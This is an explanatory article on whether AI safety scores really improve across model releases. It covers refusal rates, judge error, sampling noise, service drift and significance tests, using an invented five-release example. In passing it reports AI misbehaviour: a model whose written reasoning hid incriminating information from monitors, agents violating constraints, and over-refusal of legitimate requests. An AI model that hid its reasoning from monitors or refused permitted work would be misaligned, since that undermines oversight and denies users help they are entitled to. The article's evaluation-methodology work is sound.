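# Testing whether AI safety scores improve across model releases: trend, noise and statistical significance

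## The claim that newer models are safer, and the terms needed to test it

Companies that build large language models usually publish safety test results when they release a new version. Testers give the model harmful requests, or place it in a situation where it could misbehave, and score how often it behaves acceptably. Academic groups and independent testers run similar tests on models from many companies. If the scores for successive versions rise when plotted by release date, the obvious interpretation is that models are getting safer.

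Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, drew a chart of this kind for 72 models. They had each model control a simulated hospital robot and gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. They plotted each model's violation rate, the share of its responses that broke medical ethics principles, against its release date. The rank correlation was −0.612, on a scale where 0 means no consistent relation and −1 means that every newer model violated less than every older one. They took this to mean that "more recently released models tend to be safer".

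Developers make similar claims about their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), claimed similar progress for Anthropic's models over six months of 2025.

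A rising line through a few models' safety scores is weak evidence by itself that newer models are safer. Scores vary for reasons unrelated to safety, so even if nothing had changed between versions, about half of such lines would slope upward.

Whether newer models appear safer also depends on the test. Nakao and Takemoto found that violation rates fell consistently with release date for Claude (Anthropic's models) and GPT (OpenAI's), and less clearly for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that attacks succeeded more often on the newer generation of GPT and Claude, and less often on the newer Qwen. For GPT, the increase came from multimodal prompts, which combine text with another medium such as images; GPT improved slightly on text-only prompts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous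 AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, about the split expected by chance.

### What goes into a safety score

A *release* is a named model version that its developer makes available to users. GPT‑5.6 Sol is one release and GPT‑6 Astra is another.

A *prompt set* is the fixed list of test questions or scenarios that evaluators use to score releases. SimpleSafetyTests, for instance, has 100 short prompts such as "How can I make a bomb?" *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines it with four other benchmarks into a single evaluation.

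A *run* is one complete pass of a release through an evaluation. Sending those 100 prompts to GPT‑6 Astra and collecting the responses is one run. Sending them again with the same settings is a second run, and it may well give a different score, because language models generate text partly at random. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, evaluators often treat models as if the same input always gave the same output.

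A *judge* then labels each response as safe, unsafe, refused or answered. The judge can be a person, a simple classifier or another language model. Kaiyom and colleagues used GPT‑4o and Llama 3.1 405B and averaged their scores. Nakao and Takemoto used GPT‑5.4 and checked 45 responses by hand.

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to answer. Some developers report a similar measure, such as Anthropic's "harmless response rate", which also counts answers that do not help with the harm.

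The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. An adversarial prompt is a harmful request that an attacker has altered to get past the model's safety training, for example by adding a string of gibberish. If 200 such prompts draw 30 harmful responses, the attack success rate is 15%. A model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful, so the attack success rate can be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, found that counting every non-refusal as a success overstated the number of harmful responses by a factor of two to three when the attacks ran against the model they had evolved on, and by a factor of six to sixteen when they had evolved on a model from a different generation.

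*Over-refusal* means declining harmless prompts that the model should answer. A classic example is a badly calibrated model refusing "How can I kill a docker process?", a routine question about stopping a program, because of the word "kill". Evaluators track over-refusal because otherwise a model could score well by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out that a model that refused everything would get the highest score if only refusals of harmful prompts counted. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts can rise together. Anthropic reported that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones.

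### Five invented releases

To illustrate the statistical terms, suppose a developer releases five models at equal intervals. An evaluator tests each model on the same 400 harmful prompts, in four runs per model, and gets average refusal rates of 90, 93, 91, 95 and 96 percent.

Those averages are *means*, the sum of the values divided by how many there are. If the first release refused 365, 361, 358 and 356 of the 400 prompts in its four runs, its refusal rates were 91.25%, 90.25%, 89.5% and 89%, and their mean is 90%.

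The *standard deviation* is the typical distance of a single value from the mean. To calculate it, we square each run's distance from the mean of 90, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root. The result here is just under 1 percentage point. We assume that single runs of every release in the series have a standard deviation of 1 point.

A mean of four runs is steadier than any one run, since high and low runs partly cancel. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate such as a mean. For a mean of independent runs it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

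$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.5 \text{ points}$$

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. If the 1-point standard deviation is a known quantity, the 95% interval runs about two standard errors either side of the mean, so from 89 to 91 for the first release. The 95% describes the method: over many repetitions of the whole exercise, intervals built this way would contain the true value 95% of the time. (An evaluator who had to estimate the standard deviation from only four runs would need a wider interval, about 3.2 standard errors each way.)

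The straight line that describes the whole series is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the five points. The *slope* of that line is the average change in score per release, which is 1.4 points in this series. A *residual* is the actual score at a release minus the height of the line there.

| Release | Mean refusal rate (%) | Height of line (%) | Residual (points) |
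|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 93 | 91.6 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 91 | 93.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 95 | 94.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 96 | 95.8 | +0.2 |

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no real difference or trend, for instance that two releases have the same underlying refusal rate on these prompts, or that the true slope is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

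The mean score fell from 93 to 91 between the second and third releases. Each mean has a standard error of 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, and the 2-point gap is 2.8 standard errors wide. If the two releases were really equal, a gap at least that wide in either direction would turn up about five times in a thousand, so p ≈ 0.005. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often misread it that way, and it doesn't measure how big or important a difference is.

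### Three questions that often pass for one

The claim that newer models are safer can mean that one release scores higher than another, that scores rise over many releases, or that the models have become less likely to cause harm. People often cite evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

**Do two releases differ?** In the invented series, the last release scores 6 points higher than the first, a difference of more than eight standard errors. The third release scores significantly lower than the second. Each comparison is sound, but an evaluator who looked at only one of them would get a misleading picture of the series.

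Differences can also be statistically significant but small. *HelpBench* (2026), which scores models on the privacy, safety and security advice they give, compared successive versions within model families. Every difference had a p-value below 0.001, but the changes ranged only from −3% to +2%, except for one Qwen model that gained 16%. The paper concluded that models were not substantially improving over time.

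Whether a newer model is safer than the one before it can depend on the product tested and its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message). In tests through its programming interface without a system prompt, Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer website, the newer model scored higher, at 99.53% against 98.54%. The reported margins of error, all under one point, are too small to explain either gap.

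A comparison of two releases, however precise, can't show whether safety scores trend upward over many releases. In the Gemma study, attack success rates were 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Safety therefore appears to improve from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4 but decline from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Gemma 3 did worst in all three repetitions of the experiment, although the study notes that three repetitions cannot establish significance.

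Nakao and Takemoto had far more data points, and their trend is hard to attribute to chance. Among 45 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), later release dates still predicted fewer violations after they adjusted for model size and family. But a trend across the whole market doesn't show that any given developer's models improved steadily. The correlation was weaker among the 26 proprietary models (−0.403, p = 0.041), and that group included GPT‑3.5 Turbo, a much older model with a violation rate of 93.3%.

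A statistically significant trend can also show newer models doing worse. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated 14,420 real conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT‑3.5 to GPT‑5.1 in all four countries, and in India it went from 10.9% to 28.9%. The p-values were below 0.0001, but the correlations were weak, between −0.055 and −0.215. Newer models also handled later conversations, so the study could not fully separate the effect of the model from other changes over time. For example, people may have started asking riskier questions.

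A statistical test on the scores cannot settle whether safety itself has improved, because that depends on what the prompts cover and whether behaviour in the safety test carries over to real use. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assessed three generations of GPT on 70 mental-health conversations each. Newer models were better at recognising that a user was in danger, but they were also more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. Their advice-safety scores fell with each generation, from 9.70 to 9.39 to 9.28. Whether those models became safer depends on how much weight each change deserves, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

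OpenAI similarly reported that GPT‑6 Astra had improved in alignment, but that its written reasoning had become less likely to include incriminating information, which makes misbehaviour harder for a monitor to catch. Some benchmark makers explicitly limit what a good score means. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* treats a good grade as a sign of low risk relative to other available models, and only for the hazards it tests. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that their evaluation could not designate any model as safe.

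Across the five invented releases, the refusal rate on these 400 prompts is certainly higher at the end than at the start. Over-refusal is unknown, as is anything else the prompts don't cover. The upward trend is less certain. The third release sits 2 points below the trend line, four times the standard error of its mean, so chance differences between runs are a poor explanation for the dip. Something else moves the scores from one release to the next, and with only five releases it could conceivably have produced the slope of 1.4 points without any underlying trend.

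## Why one model gets different safety scores

Two runs of the same release can give different scores partly because text generation is random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, randomness in the environment where an AI agent works, and the evaluation procedure as causes. For a deployed model's safety scores, it helps to separate five sources of variation, because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

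| Source of variation | What changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of answers | The model's wording, and sometimes whether it refuses | More runs, more prompts |
| Choice of prompts | Which harmful requests are on the list | More prompts, and the same prompts for every release |
| Judge error | The label on a response | One fixed judge, checked against human labels |
| Computing nondeterminism | Rounding inside the model's calculations | More runs, higher numerical precision |
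| Service drift | The deployed model or its filters | Testing releases close together in time |

*Run noise* is the variation between repeated runs of the same release under the same conditions. It comes from random sampling, computing nondeterminism and any randomness in the judge.

### Random answers and the choice of prompts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are both fairly likely as the first word of a reply, the draw can determine whether the model refuses. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, which researchers call *greedy decoding*.

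In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label over the 20 attempts. Lower temperatures made the models more consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed within five attempts for 5.1% of prompts at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one.

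The overall score moves much less than this because flips towards refusal partly offset flips away from it. The score also depends on which topics the prompts cover. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted text received full help about 46% of the time, more than any other category, so an evaluator who included more of them would report a lower refusal rate for the same model.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, put both sources into one formula. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population of prompts that the evaluator could have used. Each prompt has its own refusal probability. Some prompts draw a refusal every time, others nine times in ten, and a few hardly ever. For *n* prompts with *K* runs per prompt:

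$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{between-prompt variance} + \frac{\text{mean within-prompt variance}}{K}\right)$$

A score's variance is the square of its standard error. *Between-prompt variance* measures how much refusal probabilities differ across prompts. *Within-prompt variance* measures how much the outcome varies when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. If the model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, the within-prompt variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

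The fourth release in the invented series refuses 95% of the 400 prompts. With a single run and yes-or-no labels, the two variances always add up to the overall rate times its complement, here 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The standard error of one run is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0475}{400}} \approx 0.011, \text{ or about 1.1 points.}$$

To see what repeats do, we have to split the 0.0475 into its two parts. We assumed earlier that single runs of each release have a standard deviation of 1 point on these prompts. That fixes the within-prompt variance at 400 × 0.01² = 0.04 and leaves 0.0075 between prompts. With four runs:

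$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0075 + 0.04/4}{400}} \approx 0.0066, \text{ or about 0.66 points.}$$

Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would not fall below 0.43 points, because the 0.0075 does not depend on *K*. Only more prompts would reduce that part of the error.

Repeated runs do not reduce the standard error when all of the variance lies between prompts. Suppose the release always refuses the same 380 prompts and always answers the other 20. Every run then gives exactly 95%, and an evaluator who looked only at the variation between runs would conclude that the score had no error, but the standard error is still 1.1 points however many runs there are.

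Which standard error to report depends on the claim. The 0.5 points we calculated earlier for a mean of four runs covers only run noise. That is enough for a claim about these 400 prompts, but too small for a claim about harmful requests of this kind in general.

Miller's example uses questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller suggests adding runs until the within-prompt part of the variance is small compared with the between-prompt part.

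The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Many safety prompt sets contain several versions of the same request, such as rewordings or translations. If an evaluator made 400 prompts by rewording each of 40 requests ten ways, and the model treated all ten versions alike, the set would give only as much information as 40 independent prompts, and the standard error would be 3.4 points instead of 1.1. Miller found effects of this size in ordinary benchmarks, including a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

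Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. A model that would refuse one borderline prompt 60% of the time and another 40% of the time might now always refuse the first and never refuse the second. Variance within prompts, which repeated sampling could have averaged out, becomes variance between prompts, which remains however many repeats are run. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the irreducible part of the variance. The average score can also shift.

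Evaluators often estimate run noise from the standard deviation of the run totals, but four totals give a very rough estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variation for each prompt and averaging the results. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, this method reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 500. It works only if the randomness affects each prompt separately, so anything that pushes a whole run up or down needs a separate check.

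### Giving every release the same prompts

Prompt choice matters much less for a trend than for a single score if every release is tested on the same prompts. Suppose the evaluator had replaced 20 prompts that all five invented releases refuse with 20 that all five answer. Every refusal rate would fall by 5 points, but the slope would still be 1.4 points per release.

In general, the variance of the difference between releases A and B is

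$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The last term is the *covariance*, which is positive when the two scores tend to be high or low together. Scores on separate prompt sets have a covariance of zero. On a shared set, prompts that are hard for one release are usually hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and the difference is more precise. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, sharing the prompts halves the variance of the difference.

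There is good evidence that the same safety prompts are hard for different models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on hazardous biology questions. Models with higher refusal rates tended to refuse nearly everything that models with lower rates refused, plus more. Most of the models answered all 12 prompts on one theme, so a prompt set with more of that theme would have lowered almost every model's score.

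Using the same prompts for every release cancels only part of the noise in a comparison. If a developer trained a new release to refuse biology questions and changed nothing else, the gain in its score would depend on how many biology questions were on the list. Random sampling also still adds noise, because each release's answers are sampled separately.

Wang used more than 100,000 pairs of models to measure how much of each kind of noise is left after pairing. Wang splits the noise the same way as Miller, but calls the part from the choice of questions *data noise* and the part from random answers *prediction noise*. When both models answered the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise.

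Repeated runs are therefore more valuable for comparing models than for scoring one model. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging several answers per problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

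Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the balance could differ for refusals. Larsen's results suggest that sampling noise would still be considerable, at least for small models at ordinary temperatures.

### Errors by the judge

Some judge error is random. When the models in Larsen's study produced exactly the same text more than once, the judge (Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature) sometimes gave the copies different labels. The labels differed in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5 7B. This randomness adds to the noise between runs, and averaging over more runs reduces it.

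Systematic error doesn't average out. Two judges in Larsen's study labelled the same 35,005 responses. Llama 3.1 70B counted 87.0% of them as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku counted 80.4%, mostly because Haiku was stricter about what qualified as a full refusal. Switching from one judge to the other halfway through a series would therefore shift the refusal rate by more than 6 points even if the models hadn't changed. The simplest safeguard is to save the old responses and relabel them all with the new judge.

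A judge that makes the same errors throughout has a different effect, and it is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the true refusal rate. Let the *false positive rate* (FPR) be the share of non-refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) the share of refusals that it misses. The judge then reports

$$r(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - r)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,r$$

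*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same equation in slightly different terms. The first FPR on the right is a constant, so it shifts every release's score equally and doesn't affect the slope. The factor in front of *r* multiplies every real difference between releases, and therefore the slope.

A judge that mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of non-refusals multiplies the trend by 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the true refusal rates in the invented series were 90, 93, 91, 95 and 96 percent, this judge would report 86, 88.7, 86.9, 90.5 and 91.4 percent on average. The slope would fall by a tenth, from 1.4 to 1.26 points per release.

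Real judges can be worse than that. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). These error rates give a factor of about 0.85, which would shrink a measured trend by 15%.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the judge's score by subtracting the FPR and dividing by the factor. In practice the rates have to be estimated from a sample of responses that humans have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge wrongly accepted 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones. Even assuming unlimited test responses, it took about 200 human-labelled examples to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge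 Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the factor it divides by is close to zero.

An error in the estimated rates matters less for a trend than for a single score. If the evaluator applies the same correction to every release, the error will make the slope somewhat too steep or too shallow, but it can't turn a flat series into a rising one unless the judge is so bad that the estimated factor has the wrong sign.

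Comparing safety scores across releases depends on the judge being equally accurate on every release, which may well be false. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against thousands of human labels and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the model being tested and the type of attack. Developers change how their models phrase refusals, and a judge that recognises a blunt "I can't help with that" could miss a polite redirection.

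Suppose all five invented releases truly refused 95% of the prompts, and the judge's false positive rate stayed at 5%. If each new release phrased its refusals a little more clearly, the judge's false negative rate might fall from 5% on the first release to 1% on the last. The reported refusal rate would then climb from 90.5% to 94.3%, a slope of 0.95 points per release, even though the true rate stayed at 95%. More runs would only make the false trend look more certain. To rule this out, an evaluator needs human labels for responses from both early and late releases.

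### Different answers at temperature zero

Even with greedy decoding, which removes random sampling, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next because of how computers round numbers.

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.01. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this can change a model's output. To save time, servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one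 scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs of small open-weight models to measure how much refusals changed. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. They attributed the differences to changes in the composition of batches. The flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled. In the nine conditions for which they list the change, the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts differed by at most 2 percentage points between repeats.

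The effect varies a lot between models. In Larsen's greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

People who run a model on their own hardware can reduce this variation by calculating with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the common 16-bit formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy under greedy decoding varied between them with the 16-bit formats, but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers. An outside evaluator who calls a commercial model can't choose the number format or the batch, and has to treat the variation as part of run noise.

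If the flips are independent from run to run, averaging over repeated runs reduces their effect, as it does for any other run noise. A single greedy run is one observation, and its score should come with a standard error.

### Changes to the deployed service

Everything so far assumes that the system under test stays the same, but developers can update a commercial model, or the filters around it, without changing its name. *Service drift* is the resulting change over time in how a deployed model behaves.

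Marshall and colleagues documented it with BioTIER, the biology benchmark mentioned above. Most of them work at SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of these for ordinary users, including questions about how to evade screening of DNA orders. The other 144 are harmless questions that models should answer, though some come close to dangerous topics.

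The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. If the developer's API (the interface through which software calls a model) reported that it had blocked a response, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. Refusal rates on hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek‑V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

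On July 2 they retested four of the models with identical prompts and grading. All four had first been tested in May, five to eight weeks earlier.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May (%) | July 2 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 | +28.0 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | +0.1 |

Random variation between runs can't explain the three large changes. Each of these scores comes from ten runs of 398 prompts, so independent sampling noise gives it a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The prompts were the same on both dates. Every model's score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points.

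Gemini's score probably rose because Google added or tightened a filter, a separate classifier that commercial developers often place around a model to block dangerous requests or answers. In May, the model itself wrote all of Gemini's refusals, but in July almost all of them were API-level blocks. We therefore can't infer much from the higher score about whether the underlying model had changed.

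These shifts are large enough to change conclusions about progress. In May, Grok 4.20 was almost 35 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in July it was more than 5 points behind. Compared with GPT‑5.4's April score of 73.3%, GPT‑5.5 was 6 points worse in May and 21 points worse in July. Marshall and colleagues warn that drift complicates comparisons between models tested on different days.

SecureBio has since begun to run BioTIER regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (November 2026) reports that most models were steady over the first month but two were not. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Measuring only refusals of hazardous prompts would have missed this improvement. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% after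 early October. SecureBio traced both models' changes to how often the API blocked a response.

Repeating an evaluation on one day can't average out service drift, because every run that day tests the same version of the service. If scores vary from day to day with some drift variance, the full formula is

$$\text{variance} = \text{drift variance} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{between-prompt variance} + \frac{\text{mean within-prompt variance}}{K}\right)$$

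The first term contains neither *n* nor *K*. If the fourth invented release drifted with a standard deviation of 3 points, its score from four runs would have a standard error of 3.07 points. A hundred runs on the same day would reduce that to 3.03.

Averaging scores from several days helps if the service fluctuates around a stable level, but less if the developer has permanently replaced a filter, because the average then mixes two different systems. In that case it's better to report the scores from before and after the change separately, with dates, and to record which refusals came from the API and which from the model. Evaluators can also re-test an older release whenever they test a new one. If the older release's score has moved, something other than the new model has changed. Open-weight models avoid the problem because an evaluator can keep a copy of the weights and software.

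Testing every release in the same week removes most of the drift from a comparison. But an old release may have gained new filters since its launch, in which case the comparison describes the services available that week, not the products as they first shipped. Developers' launch reports describe each release as it was at launch, but their tests are often months apart and sometimes use different judges.

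The dip at the third invented release could come from a temporary change to the filters or from *release scatter*, meaning that the true scores of successive releases don't lie on a straight line. Four runs on a single day can't distinguish between the two.

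## Testing a slope against the right noise

The invented series rises by 1.4 points per release. To judge whether chance alone could produce a slope that steep, we need the slope's standard error, which depends on what we count as noise. Different definitions of noise can give a p-value of 0.056 or one below 0.0001 from the same 20 runs.

### The slope and its standard error

Let *x* be the release number, *y* the mean refusal rate, and *n* = 5 the number of releases. The fitted line has height *a* + *bx*, and least squares picks the *a* and *b* that minimize

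$$\sum (y_i - a - b x_i)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives *a* = ȳ − *b*x̄, where the bars mark averages. The line therefore passes through the average release number and the average score, here release 3 and 93%. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

| Release | *x* − x̄ | *y* − ȳ | Product | (*x* − x̄)² |
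|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 14 | 10 |

The slope is 14/10 = 1.4 points per release.

The standard error is easier to see if we write the slope as a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights are each release's *x* − x̄ divided by 10, so −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The third release has no effect on the slope at all, while the first and last count twice as much as the second and fourth. If the scores scatter independently around the true line with variance *s*², the variance of the weighted sum is *s*² times the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.1. In general,

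$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

We estimate *s*² from the residuals, whose squares add up to 6.4. We divide by *n* − 2 = 3 because fitting the line makes the residuals add up to zero, and also makes their products with the release number add up to zero. Once we know three residuals, these two conditions determine the other two, so there are three *degrees of freedom*. This gives *s*² = 2.13 and *s* = 1.46. The standard error of the slope is 1.46/√10 = 0.462, and the ratio of the slope to its standard error is *t* = 1.4/0.462 = 3.03.

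With only three degrees of freedom, *s* could easily be far too small by chance. Under Student's *t* distribution, which allows for this, *t* has to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. The slope is 3.03 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is 0.056, compared with 0.002 if we knew *s* exactly. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 ± 3.18 × 0.462, or −0.07 to 2.87 points per release, so the data are compatible with no trend and also with a gain of nearly 3 points per release.

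An evaluator could halve the p-value to 0.028 by testing only for an upward slope. That is legitimate for someone who decided in advance to treat a decline the same as no change, but anyone monitoring safety would presumably want to detect a decline.

### Twenty runs are not twenty releases

The evaluator has 20 scores, four for each release, and could fit the line to all of them. The slope is still 1.4, but the sum of (*x* − x̄)² rises from 10 to 40. Each release's four runs have a variance of 1, so their squared distances from their own mean add up to 3, or 15 over the five releases. The squared distances of the means from the line add 4 × 6.4 = 25.6. The residual sum of squares is therefore 40.6 on 18 degrees of freedom, so *s*² = 2.26 and the standard error is √(2.26/40) = 0.237. This gives *t* = 5.9 and a p-value below 0.0001.

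This test is wrong for the claim that the developer's models are trending upward. All four runs of the third release fall well below the line because whatever made that model score low affected all of them, but the test counts them as four independent pieces of evidence. With 100 runs per release and the same five means, *t* would be about 29, even though the developer would still have released only five models.

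*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) named this error *pseudoreplication*. One of its examples tests whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of 1 metre in a lake than at 10 metres. If a researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, a significant difference would show that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The researcher needs several spots at each depth, because the spots are the experimental units and the bags only provide measurements of them. In a safety trend, each release corresponds to a spot and each run to a bag.

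Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological experiments, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. It is easy to commit with language models too, because runs are easy to repeat. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, gives the example of a researcher who treats 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants and gets a confidence interval that is far too narrow. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that an evaluator who counts even identical reruns as independent can make any difference between two models statistically significant by adding enough reruns.

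### Which question the test should answer

Run noise is the right yardstick for one question: did these five particular releases change? Here we treat the releases as fixed and ask only whether more runs of the same models could give a flat line. A mean of four runs has a standard error of 0.5, so the slope has a standard error of 0.5/√10 = 0.158, and *t* = 8.9 on 15 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval is 1.06 to 1.74. (The 20-point regression above doesn't quite answer this question either, because its *s*² of 2.26 mixes run noise with the distances of the releases from the line.)

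We can instead ask whether the process that produces the releases has an upward trend. The developer could have trained slightly different models, and will train more, so the relevant noise is release scatter plus any run noise left in each mean. This test gives our original result, *t* = 3.03 and p = 0.056.

Many practical decisions concern particular models. A hospital choosing between two releases doesn't need to know what the developer will do next year. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* compared successors with their predecessors and found that misbehaviour rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, with both 95% intervals excluding zero. Anyone who replaced the older model with the newer one got a model that scored worse on those scenarios, whether or not the developer's models were getting worse in general. Hurlbert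 also pointed out later, in a reply to critics, that valid tests exist for certain kinds of experiment without replicated treatments.

One could go further and argue that the process question makes no sense here. The five releases are all the models the developer released, not a sample from a larger population, and the developer designed each one deliberately. On this view, there is nothing to generalize to, so run noise is the only source of noise.

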